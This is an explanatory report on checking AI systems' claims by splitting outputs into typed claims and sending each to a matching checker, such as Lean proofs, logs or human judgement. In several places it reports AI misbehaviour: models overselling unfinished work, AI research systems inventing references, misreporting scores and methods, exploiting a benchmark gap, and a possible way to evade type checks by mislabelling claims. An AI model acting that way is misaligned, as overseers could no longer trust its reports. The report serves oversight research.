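# Matching Verification Methods to Claim Types in AI Oversight

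## What checking an AI system's claims involves

AI systems now write mathematical proofs, forecast the results of experiments, state facts about the world and report on their own work. An overseer, who may be a company, a regulator or a single engineer, has to decide which of these claims to rely on, which to reject and which to leave open. This report deals with that part of AI oversight.

The volume of AI output makes its claims hard to check. On October 6, 2026, the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. OpenAI said its models worked for an average of three hours on each result, according to Benjamin Friedman in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). The next month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, found with the company's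 model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The AI-written draft was 250,000 pages long, according to Cutts in *AI is turning math into a science* (2026), and Alpöge posted a four-page summary rather than burden other mathematicians with the draft.

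An invented case is easier to hold in the head. An AI system has designed a controller for the cooling of a data hall, the room where a data centre keeps its servers. It hands the operator a report with these statements in it:

- Under the equations of the system's thermal model, the controller never lets the air entering the servers rise above 27 °C.
- The controller will cut the hall's cooling energy by 12% over the coming month.
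- The server maker's manual permits inlet air of up to 27 °C.
- The inlet air stayed below 27 °C throughout last night's trial.
- The system simulated 40 equipment failures, and the controller coped with all of them.
- The controller is ready for use.

Each line is a claim, meaning a single statement that the operator can accept, reject or leave unresolved. A claim's type is the kind of evidence that would settle it. A proof would settle the claim about the equations, and next month's electricity meter reading would settle the one about energy. Other claims can be checked against records, here the manual and the simulation logs. A thermometer measurement would settle the claim about temperature, and the claim about readiness for use depends on judgement.

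### From output to decision

A checker is any procedure, program or person that returns a verdict on a claim. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) includes scripts, theorem provers, human reviewers and later laboratory measurements as possible checkers. It also calls for recording the claim, its evidence and the verdict separately, so that a reviewer can later retrieve every claim whose check failed. Routing means sending each claim to a checker chosen based on the claim's type. The obvious alternative is to give the whole report to one general judge, a person or another AI model.

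An oversight pipeline with routing therefore runs in a fixed order. The AI system produces its output, a person or program splits the output into claims and sorts them, the checkers return verdicts, and the overseer decides what to do. The last two steps are easy to confuse, but the same verdict can justify different actions. An overseer could still allow a supervised trial of the controller if the 12% energy saving is unverified, but probably should not if the manual's temperature limit is unverified. *FactReview* (2026), a system for reviewing scientific papers, marks each claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified, and attaches advice on how to use the result. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a brain-imaging research platform that ties each verdict to a next action and can hand the decision to a human expert.

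A checker can accept a false claim (false acceptance) or reject a true one (false rejection). It may also return no verdict, so its coverage, the share of claims on which it gives a verdict, matters too. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, and getting an invalid step past it is very hard. But many important tasks are hard to formalise, as *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) points out, and a proof assistant could check only one of the operator's six claims, the one about the equations.

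### When checking is easier than producing

Oversight looks feasible because checking work often takes less effort than doing it. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. A team of engineers needs years to build a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Wei also notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that some things take longer to check than to produce. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

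Preparation can make claims easier to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases saves a reviewer from reading the code line by line. In the data hall, an operator who installed thermometers beforehand can check last night's trial in minutes.

Wei derives a "verifier's law" from the asymmetry, which says that how easily developers can train AI to do a task depends on how verifiable the task is. Training is easier when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than just passed or failed. If training works best where checks are good, it may reward output that merely looks good on the remaining tasks. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports something like this from heavy use of Anthropic's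 Opus 4.5 and 4.6, since superseded. The models oversold unfinished work mostly on large, difficult tasks that a program could not easily check. This is one user's experience with an unusual workload, but if the pattern is general, false claims will be most common where checkers are weakest.

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, thinks the intuition that checking is easier than solving rests on a biased sample. His post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* traces it to the class of problems that computer scientists call NP, which is roughly the class whose solutions are easy to check. Some of these problems are widely believed to be hard to solve, but that would show only that checking is easier than solving among problems with easy checks, which is much less impressive. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning one that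 eventually stops running. Such a program is easy to write, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

The replies under the post are where the argument gets interesting for oversight. One commenter answered that a person who delegates work need not settle the borderline cases. Someone who wants a program that halts, and receives one whose halting depends on an unsolved problem, can send it back and ask for a plainer one. Another commenter made a similar point about proof: the producer in the halting example offered no argument that the program halts, and the overseer can demand one and refuse any argument too hard to follow. (The price is false rejection, since some true claims come with no argument the overseer can follow.)

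Another respondent objected that sending work back stops helping once the producer is searching for cases that fool the checker, because the producer needs only one input that the checker gets wrong. The optimists answered that a flaw is usually easy to recognise once somebody points it out, so other AI systems can look for flaws and people can confirm them. A sceptic replied that confirming flaws one at a time never establishes that none are left. In the data hall, one sequence of weather and server load that overheats the room refutes the claim "never above 27 °C", but no number of nights without overheating proves it.

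Formal language theory, the study of rules that generate strings of symbols, has a precise version of the same split between producing and checking. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) reports that for context-sensitive grammars, the time needed to produce an example grows roughly as the cube of its length, while deciding whether a given string belongs to the language is PSPACE-complete, which in practice means exponential time. But producing an example also becomes hard, even for simpler grammars, when the example must satisfy a constraint on meaning. Whether checking is easier than producing therefore depends on the exact task given to each side.

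Experiments mostly suggest, with qualifications, that language models check answers more reliably than they produce them. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models grade the steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Except on a few problems, their grades agreed with human annotators more often than their steps were correct. A model that approved every step would agree with the annotators exactly as often as its steps were correct, so the higher agreement shows that the models could tell some correct steps from incorrect ones. However, the agreement rate does not show whether their mistakes were mostly false acceptances or false rejections. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained open models on invented facts and found that the models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. When the researchers then trained the models on a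 changed answer, the models gave the new answer but confirmed the old one too. Such a checker would pass both the current temperature limit in the server manual and the one it replaced.

### What "hard to verify" covers

Claims can be hard to check for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Some just take a lot of work to check. For example, an expert needs many hours to read all of a controller's code for faults, but more money or a better tool would solve that problem.

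Other claims can't be checked until the outcome arrives. If an AI system predicts next month's electricity bill, overseers have to wait for the bill, however much they spend on checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of verification as rising with the delay before feedback and with the scarcity of experienced people, and concludes that overseers will have to ration checks and sample. When feedback is slow, overseers are tempted to accept a short-term proxy, such as one week of low electricity use, in place of the outcome.

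Other claims have no agreed standard. The engineer and the insurer may mean different things by "ready for use", and waiting will not resolve the difference. *Benchmarking Real Work* draws the same distinction when it calls a task fuzzy either because its goal is unclear or because success is hard to check even with a clear goal. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a more formal version with three kinds of task. In a fully verifiable task, the input alone determines the right answer. In an "ideally verifiable" task, further context would determine it, and a checker with that context can work efficiently. In an unverifiable task, people would still disagree even with all the context. Most of the operator's six claims are in the second group, and much of the checking consists of finding the missing context.

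A task can also look uncheckable because the attempts are so bad. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a test in which 12 models from successive generations attempted the same research-reproduction task, and each attempt was scored against 14 requirements. The earliest attempts were so far off that a checker would have had almost nothing to grade. Once models produced partial implementations, the same requirements distinguished better attempts from worse ones.

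### Counting a checker's errors

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. Two checkers judge every claim. Each wrongly rejects 5% of the true claims, but one catches more of the false claims than the other.

| | Catches 90% of false claims | Catches 40% of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| False claims refused | 90 | 40 |
| False claims accepted | 10 | 60 |
| True claims refused | 45 | 45 |
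| True claims accepted | 855 | 855 |
| All accepted claims | 865 | 915 |
| False share of accepted claims | 1.2% | 6.6% |

With no checker, 10% of the claims the overseer relies on would be false. The weaker checker reduces that to 6.6%, a small improvement for the loss of 45 true claims. In general, if a share *b* of claims is false, and the checker accepts a share *m* of the false claims and rejects a share *r* of the true ones, the false share of accepted claims is *bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*)).

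The value of *b* in that formula depends on the source of the claims and can change over time. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger reports on a search for counterexamples to mathematics papers on the preprint server arXiv. The search found a central claim that needed reworking in 5.95% of 656 papers from before August 2026, and in 1.46% of 137 papers from August and September. If the stronger checker reviewed papers with these error rates, the false share of accepted papers would fall from about 0.7% to under 0.2%. But the sound share of rejected papers would rise from just under half to nearly four in five, so most rejections would become false alarms even though the checker had not changed.

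Low coverage can cancel the benefit of a low error rate. If the stronger checker gives verdicts on only 600 of the 1,000 claims, in the same proportions, it accepts 519, of which 6 are false. The other 400 contain 40 more false claims. An overseer who also accepts the unresolved claims relies on 919 claims, of which 46, or 5%, are false.

### Arguments for and against routing

One reason to route claims to specialised checks is that each check settles a specific question. A proof assistant settles whether a proof is valid, and a search of a bibliographic database settles whether a cited paper exists. Because the task is narrow, an overseer can also try the check on claims with known answers and measure how often it accepts false claims and rejects true ones. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research system of the same name that uses such checks, comparing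 reported numbers with the evaluator's logs and descriptions of method with the experimental logs. The paper's audit of 75 AI-written papers suggests that reading the finished text is a poor substitute, because the failures it found do not show in the prose. In the worst system, 21% of the references did not exist, and in another comparison the reported score held up in as few as 42% of a system's papers.

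*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) tests a checker called Sauron on the work of an AI personal assistant. Sauron compares exact claims, such as a stored dollar amount, mechanically with the source, and passes claims that need interpretation to a separate AI model. The researchers built 637 pairs, each containing a clean episode and the same episode with a planted fault. Sauron flagged 97% of the faulty versions and 2% of the clean ones. An AI judge that read only the assistant's reply flagged clean versions more often than faulty ones, at 68% and 51%.

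Routing might also save human attention, because people would check only what machines cannot settle. Louadi (2026) measured this in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* for ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 with machine-checkable proofs. The proofs totaled 20.6 megabytes, while the statements an expert still had to read totaled only 55.6 kilobytes.

The first objection to routing is that a general judge is simpler and may do as well if it sees the same evidence. When Sanayei and colleagues gave their reply-only judge the full record of the assistant's actions, it flagged 84% of the faulty versions and 13% of the clean ones, which closed much of the gap with Sauron. They also tried sending Sauron's exact claims to the AI model instead of the mechanical comparison, and accuracy barely changed. This is direct evidence that sorting claims can make a system more complex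 without making it more accurate, but exact claims were fairly rare in that test, so it is weak evidence about reports full of numbers or proofs.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to saving attention at all. They argue that a theorem becomes knowledge when people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that mechanical checking does none of this. The objection matters less to an overseer who only needs to know whether a controller is safe than it does to a mathematician. Louadi's figures show a more practical problem, because those few kilobytes contained 218 definitions written for the task, and an expert has to check each one.

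Sorting claims by type can also introduce errors. "The controller keeps the hall below 27 °C" could be a theorem about equations, a forecast or a report of a measurement, and a sorter that picks the wrong one gets a sound verdict on the wrong question. If one in ten of the false claims in the table above went to a checker that cannot detect the error, 19 false claims would get through instead of 10, and the false share of accepted claims would rise from 1.2% to 2.2%. Reading a claim correctly may well be harder than checking it. On another test, Sauron disagreed with human graders in 65 cases, of which 62 were about how to read the criterion and three were about what the evidence showed.

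The overall error rate is also harder to measure than the argument for routing assumes. *The Verification Tax* (2026) derives lower bounds on how much labelled data an auditor needs to test whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the auditor wants a margin of error proportional to the model's error rate, halving the error rate at least quadruples the data needed. For a chain of components, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the chain's length.

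Finally, claims depend on one another. If a conclusion needs five accepted claims to be true, and each independently has the table's 1.2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is nearly 6%. Checking claims separately can also miss the link between them. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a report by an AI research system whose method satisfied a boundary condition exactly. This could be checked mathematically, but no adequate record tied the completed runs to the version of the code that had this property.

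## Splitting a report into claims and sorting them by type

AI systems seldom hand over a tidy list of claims. Suppose the operator of the data hall asks for exact figures, and the AI system sends back a revised report:

> The new control law provably keeps the modelled hall below 27 °C at loads up to 400 kW. It cut fan energy by 18% over 50 simulated runs, and a cited study found a similar saving. The hall is now at 24 °C. Next month's trial will save at least 10%, with probability 0.8. The controller is safe to install.

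(The control law is the rule that turns temperature readings into fan speeds, and the load is the power the servers draw.) Before checking can start, someone has to separate the claims in this paragraph, word each one so a checker can understand it on its own, and assign it a type.

### Extracting the claims

A language model usually extracts the claims by following written instructions. The instructions in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) ask for every checkable claim in an answer, especially facts, calculations and statements about causes, and require each claim to make sense without the full answer. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026), which describes a system for drafting scientific papers under human control, defines a claim more broadly, as any sentence or clause that asserts something of substance. This includes interpretations, comparisons and limitations, but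 not transitions or rhetoric.

Instructions written for fact-checking tend to discard claims that an overseer needs. The filter in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) classifies opinions and most speculation about the future as unverifiable. It would probably drop both the forecast for next month's trial and the statement that the controller is safe to install, even though the operator's decision depends heavily on them. An extractor built for oversight should keep both, since the trial will show whether the forecast was right and a person can judge whether the controller is safe.

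A sentence taken out of a report often no longer shows what its pronouns refer to. In "It cut fan energy by 18%", the extractor has to replace "it" with "the new control law". A checker would also want to know which controller the saving is relative to, but the report doesn't name one. The extractor should mark the baseline as unspecified instead of filling in a plausible guess, which would create a claim the AI system never made.

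*VetScore* (2026), a system for checking answers to veterinary questions, includes a hand check of 120 passages that a model had split into claims. Eleven had problems: five splits shifted the meaning slightly, three were incomplete, two left a word like "it" unresolved, and one produced a claim with no information in it. Correcting the splits changed the scores of the affected passages by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120. That is reassuring for someone who wants an overall score, but less so for an operator who relies on a single limit, because the proof no longer covers the claim if "up to 400 kW" becomes "around 400 kW".

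Keeping the original sentence next to the reworded claim makes such drift easier to spot. The record format in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* links each claim to the draft it came from and to its evidence, including the field a checker read and the value it found. When someone corrects a claim, the old version and its verdict stay in the log.

### Cutting too fine or too coarse

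An extractor that splits too finely might reduce the first sentence of the report to "The control law keeps the hall below 27 °C". The proof doesn't support that claim, because it covers only a model of the hall, and only up to 400 kW. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, describe a trade-off in which very small facts often omit context that a checker needs, while broad statements are too coarse for a precise verdict. Their system keeps a small core fact and attaches its conditions as qualifiers, so that a checker can mark an error in the fact or in a particular condition. They report that it verifies claims against evidence better than existing splitting methods do. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) keeps the small pieces as they are and compensates for the missing context later, by scoring the evidence found for each piece against the full original claim.

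Splitting a report too coarsely causes a different error. If "It cut fan energy by 18% over 50 simulated runs, and a cited study found a similar saving" is left as one claim, a checker may find the simulation logs and accept the whole sentence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a model repeatedly accepted multipart statements based on evidence for only some of their parts. A coarse claim is also hard to route to the right check, because its parts may need different evidence. In this example, the first half needs the logs and the second needs the study.

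Even a good split may not improve the verdict if every claim is judged against the same evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 complicated rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 smaller claims. Annotators marked the sentences in news articles that were relevant to each small claim. Splitting helped a language model judge the original rumours when each small claim came with its own evidence. When every small claim came with the same full block of evidence, splitting gave no improvement and often made the verdicts worse. Since people had picked out the evidence by hand, the gain is probably near the best case. But the result favours routing over splitting a report and giving one judge the whole file for every piece, which many pipelines might try first.

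### Assigning a type

A claim's type depends on the evidence that would settle it, so the operator's two claims get different types even though both are about temperature.

| Claim | Type | Route | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control law keeps the modelled hall below 27 °C at loads up to 400 kW | Proof | Proof assistant | Does the model match the real hall? |
| The control law cut fan energy by 18% over 50 simulated runs | Record | Simulation logs | Compared with which controller? |
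| The cited study found a similar saving | Record | The study itself | How close is "similar"? |
| The hall was at 24 °C when the system wrote the report | Measurement | Independent thermometer | Where in the hall? Did the system copy the figure from a log? |
| Next month's trial will save at least 10%, with probability 0.8 | Future outcome | Store the forecast now, score it after the trial | 10% of fan energy, or of all cooling energy? |
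| The controller is safe to install | Judgement | A qualified person | Which of the other claims does it depend on? |

The temperature claim is the easiest to missort. A log entry of 24 °C shows only what the sensor reported, so if the sensor is faulty, a checker that treats the claim as a record will pass a wrong reading that was copied correctly. The claim about the study is less doubtful. A checker can look up the saving in the document, but if the study found 11%, someone still has to decide whether that is similar to 18%. The safety claim is the most doubtful of the six, because it depends on several of the others and could be false even if all of them were true.

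Some evidence suggests that sorting is worthwhile, because errors differ greatly by claim type. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, trained a small checker and sorted its mistakes. On general claims, its most common mistake was accepting a claim because the wording resembled the source. On scientific claims, 41% of its errors came from excessive caution, and on mathematical claims, 43% came from bad arithmetic. They also show a larger checker rejecting "Water boils at 100C" because the source gave the boiling point as 212F. A larger model would make fewer of these mistakes, and perhaps different ones, but fixing one kind would still do little to reduce the others.

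The AI systems that produce claims show a similar pattern. In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) had four models extract clauses from 510 commercial contracts. When the models correctly identified a clause as present, they got its content wrong at similar overall rates, from 51% to 57% across the four models. The error rate was 29–35% for dates and deadlines, but 65–74% for numbers and obligations. These levels depend on a strict AI grader that failed an extract for dropping an exception, and only five of the 41 clause types were numeric, but all four models did much worse on numbers and obligations than on dates.

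All of those claims count as records here, because the contract settles each one. Five types may therefore be too few for some purposes. For example, an operator might reasonably want a stricter check for a clause like "inlet air may reach 27 °C, except during maintenance" than for the manual's publication date.

### ScientistOne and its audit

The fullest worked example of typed checking is ScientistOne, the AI research system that Meng and colleagues built at Google Cloud and described in May 2026. It follows a standard of their own called Chain-of-Evidence, under which every claim must trace back, through recorded steps, to a source. The standard names four types of claim. A program called the Claim Verifier then checks the draft of each paper, using a different rule for each type:

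| Claim type | Evidence that the standard requires | What the Claim Verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | The cited work exists in a scholarly database and fits the paper's description of it | Finds the bibliography entry, then asks an AI model whether the work's abstract supports the claim |
| Numerical | A recorded output, such as an execution log | Compares the number with the cited log line or other recorded source, within a tolerance and allowing for units |
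| Methodological | The code that implements the method | Compares the wording with the cited part of the experiment log |
| Conclusion | Supporting claims, joined by reasoning that others can verify | Has no separate rule |

While drafting, the system tags each claim with its evidence, such as a line in the experiment log or a citation key. The Claim Verifier picks the rule that fits each claim and drops claims that have no source. An AI model then rewrites or removes the sentences that failed. The main safeguard for conclusions comes before drafting, when another AI step looks for contradictions and overclaiming.

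The standard requires claims about methods to be checked against the code, but the verifier uses a weaker check and looks for matching words in a log. This may explain why one ScientistOne paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model when its code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one.

Meng and colleagues leave theoretical properties and qualitative observations out of the four types because checking them takes expertise or subjective judgement. That would exclude the operator's theorem and safety claim, and the forecast has no obvious place either. An automated reviewer rejected 9 of ScientistOne's 15 papers, and Meng and colleagues trace rejections partly to phrases like "near-optimal", which the verifier doesn't fully cover. "Near-optimal" is also hard to sort, since it could be a theorem about the distance from the best possible solution or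 just praise.

The team audited 75 papers from ScientistOne and four other research systems, each of which wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer systems. The audit reran the submitted code to see whether it reproduced the reported score, and searched scholarly databases for every reference. AI judges, voting by majority, looked for code that broke the task's rules and for method sections that described a different algorithm from the one in the code.

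| System | Scores reproduced | Papers with rule-breaking code | References that don't exist | Methods that match the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

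(The score check covers 12 papers per system because one problem's score depends on the speed of the hardware.)

Sorting claims by type is useful because passing one check was little evidence of passing the others. DeepScientist reported its scores accurately but invented a fifth of its references. AI Scientist-v2 invented no references but often reported a score that its submitted code didn't produce, sometimes because the score belonged to another run. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score within about 3% of the rerun, but its code didn't contain the algorithm it described.

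ScientistOne's first place is weaker evidence because Meng and colleagues wrote the standard, designed the audit and built the winning system to meet the standard. They also adapted the rival systems to the five problems. They attribute most of AI Scientist-v2's rule-breaking to a poor fit between that system and the benchmark, and advise leaving the system out of comparisons on rules and methods. People confirmed the failures that the audit flagged in the first three checks, but the team didn't estimate how many failures the audit missed. It missed at least one by ScientistOne, in a paper whose code exploits a gap in the benchmark by shuffling table columns. Only one of the five AI judges flagged the paper, and three were needed for a majority.

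A further check on ScientistOne's papers gives a rare count of extraction errors. The verifier extracted 639 numerical claims and matched 627 of them to the log. Meng and colleagues judged that only two to four of the 12 failures, which were less than 2% of the claims, were real mismatches. Most of the 12 occurred because the extractor misread the paper and mistook something else for an experimental result, such as the "80GB" in the name of a graphics card or a subscript in a formula.

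### Letting a model choose its own tools

A looser design lets a model decide how to check each claim instead of sorting claims into fixed types. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 four tools: a web search, two searches of scholarly papers, and a way to run code. The instructions describe which tool suits which claims, but the model chooses, and it may answer "uncertain". Of 95 claims, it judged 87 correctly and 2 incorrectly, and answered "uncertain" on 6. With only web search, the same model judged 93 correctly and 2 incorrectly.

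On these figures, the model answered six fewer claims when it had the extra tools and the option to abstain, and it made no fewer errors. The test could hardly have shown a benefit, though, because the model got 92 of the claims right without tools. Yang also didn't score whether the model picked the right tool, so we can't tell from the result whether the model chose badly or the tools didn't help.

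*A Verifier-Guided Explainable Reasoning Framework* (Vo, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter arrangement for exam-style questions. A small router sends logic questions to Z3, a program that tests whether a set of statements can all be true together, and physics questions to a solver that works with formulas and units. The solver's answer replaces the language model's only when the solver's confidence is at least 0.98. This happened on 43 of 274 physics questions, correcting 26 or 27 errors, depending on the version of the model, and introducing two. Physics accuracy rose by about nine percentage points, to about 40%.

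That is a good result for a checker that acts so rarely, but it measures the solver's performance, not the router's. Distinguishing a logic puzzle from a physics problem is also much easier than distinguishing a record from a measurement. A model that chooses its own tools can handle unforeseen claims, but it may check two similar claims in different ways, which makes its error rate harder to measure.

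### How often sorting goes wrong

*VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) comes closer to measuring sorting errors. In the test, an optimisation program picks credit cards for a household, and a language model explains the choice as a list of claims. The model labels each claim with a type and cites evidence from the program's output. VERITYGATE then checks that the evidence exists, that the names and numbers match the output, and that the evidence is the kind the declared type requires. For instance, a claim that a card is worth its annual fee must cite the break-even calculation for that fee.

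After one chance to correct its mistakes, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 still failed on 841 claims, about 46% of the total. All 841 cited the wrong kind of evidence, and only one also had a wrong number. For the other two models tested, 97% and 99% of failures involved the wrong kind of evidence. A second chance made no clear difference for Sonnet. In a smaller rerun, 138 of 139 such failures had evidence attached, but not the required kind.

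The check compares the evidence with the type that the model declared, so a failure could mean wrong evidence for the right type or right evidence for the wrong type, and these figures therefore don't measure how often claims were mislabelled. The original prompt didn't specify which evidence each type required, although the correction messages did. Three people reviewed 25 of the rejections, and a majority agreed with 22 of them, but one reviewer often accepted looser evidence. All the claims were about credit cards. At most, the result shows that these models were much worse at matching claims to the right kind of evidence than at copying numbers correctly.

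A system could also evade the check by labeling its claims as either of the two types, out of Gupta's six, that require no particular kind of evidence. This loophole matters more for oversight than for credit cards. Gupta didn't test deliberate evasion, but one claim got through by accident because the model had declared no names or numbers for the program to inspect. An overseer should therefore assign types from the text of the claim, using a sorter that the claim's author doesn't control.

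In Jha and colleagues' Paper Pilot, a model labels each claim by type, such as method or result, and also as a grounded fact, an inference, an assumption or a placeholder for missing information. The manuscript's owner can change either label. The validation plan includes measuring how often the model's labels match the owner's, which is the figure an overseer would most want. But the experiments so far test other parts of the system, mainly whether its rules stop models from inventing citations, and leave label accuracy to future work.

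### When the type is uncertain

Because so little is known about sorting errors, a pipeline needs a rule for claims that a sorter can't place with confidence. A simple rule is to check the claim by both plausible methods and accept it only if it passes both. If the results disagree, or if running both checks isn't practical, the claim goes to a person. If two sorters working separately assign a claim different types, that is a reasonable sign that it needs this treatment, though both can also make the same mistake.

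To check the claim that the hall is at 24 °C, the operator would read both the log and an independent thermometer. If the log shows 24 °C and the thermometer shows 29 °C, the operator has caught a false claim that checking the log alone would have missed, and has probably found a bad sensor too. But requiring a claim to pass both checks also means rejecting more true claims. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and their errors are independent, the combined rate is 9.75%. That is tolerable for a few doubtful claims but wasteful for a whole report.

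Logs and documents don't help when the doubt is about what a claim means. Neither can show how close a "similar" saving has to be, so that claim should go straight to a person. The person may not need to rule on it, because they can ask the AI system to restate it as "the study found a saving of 11% in fan energy", which can be checked against the document alone.

Some claims will stay in doubt even then, and the overseer should record them as unresolved. Akhter and colleagues found that when a checker was unsure about part of a rumour, abstaining harmed the overall verdict much less than a confident wrong answer did.

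## Checking mathematical claims with a proof assistant

A proof would settle one claim in the operator's report, that the new control law keeps the modelled hall below 27 °C at loads up to 400 kW. If the AI system supplies a Lean file and reports that Lean has checked the proof, what the operator can conclude depends on what the file contains and how thoroughly someone has checked it.

A Lean file contains a formal statement, which is the theorem written in Lean's language, and a proof. The proof is usually a series of short commands that Lean expands into a fully explicit argument. The kernel, a small part of Lean, then checks each step of that argument. The commands and the software that expands them can contain mistakes, but the design relies on the kernel to reject any bad argument that results. Most files also import Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems, so a proof can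 cite a standard inequality instead of proving it again. Mathlib holds nearly 300,000 theorems, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in the official kernel? In practice, answering the third question largely means checking which axioms the proof uses, and answering the fourth means checking whether independent kernels also accept the proof.

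People who write their own proofs in good faith can usually rely on the blue check marks that Lean's editor puts beside proved theorems. But the official guide, *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with malicious ones, which may mislead the user or exploit bugs, and recommends stricter checks for both.

### Does the formal statement match the claim?

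Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Xena post shows a plausible attempt to state it in Lean, which looks like this with shorter names:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The second line reads "for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is at least 3, then xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ". This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, because a statement can be well formed without being true, but no valid proof of it exists. The mistake would therefore lead to a false rejection, which is annoying but fairly safe.

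A misstatement that weakens the claim is more dangerous, because the weaker version may be easy to prove. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) deliberately builds one from a version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number n from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes, p and q. The formal statement required (p + q) − n = 0 instead of p + q = n. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the condition for every n. The proof passed all six kernel checks. Karazoupis then tested the pair against 999,998 even numbers, and it gave the right sum only for 6.

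A reader who knows how Lean subtracts could spot this flaw in a single line. Karazoupis planted it, so the experiment doesn't show how often such flaws occur. OpenAI's October release provides some evidence of how often they do. According to the Xena post, about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code (13%) have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. The post also gives the share of the 722 papers with Lean code as around 45%, or about 325 papers, which would lower the 13% to 12%. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, so the company made no false statement here. But an overseer who treated "comes with Lean code" as "proved in Lean" would falsely accept these results.

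A much smaller audit found the same kind of problem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's audit of the 26 Lean files behind its own pages, using the four questions. AI instances wrote the website. Six kernel checks accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. The audit left another 20 possible mismatches for later. In most of these, the file proved something about its own definition while the page discussed the real thing. The counts are rough because AI agents did the reading, but both cases suggest that an overseer should worry more about what a file states than about whether its proof is valid.

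How much reading this takes varies widely. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib already defined it, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the definition. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. The definition also excludes the point 1, where the function blows up. The Lean and Mathlib communities put this statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's 17 million lines proved exactly that statement, so nobody had to read those lines to know what they established.

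The same release contains theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function, and three of these have statements original to the release. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the three statements clause by clause and finds that two depend on a strict inequality. Without it, those two would be false, because they would cover some genuine zeros that don't lie where the statements place them. A reader who relied on the vetted definition of the Riemann hypothesis would still have to check all three statements separately.

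The classification of finite simple groups is a much harder case. This theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which are the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof, but Mathlib doesn't yet define most of the exceptional groups on the list. The file stating the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-written library called Tau Ceti, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions a reader would need to check. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups, and considered the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

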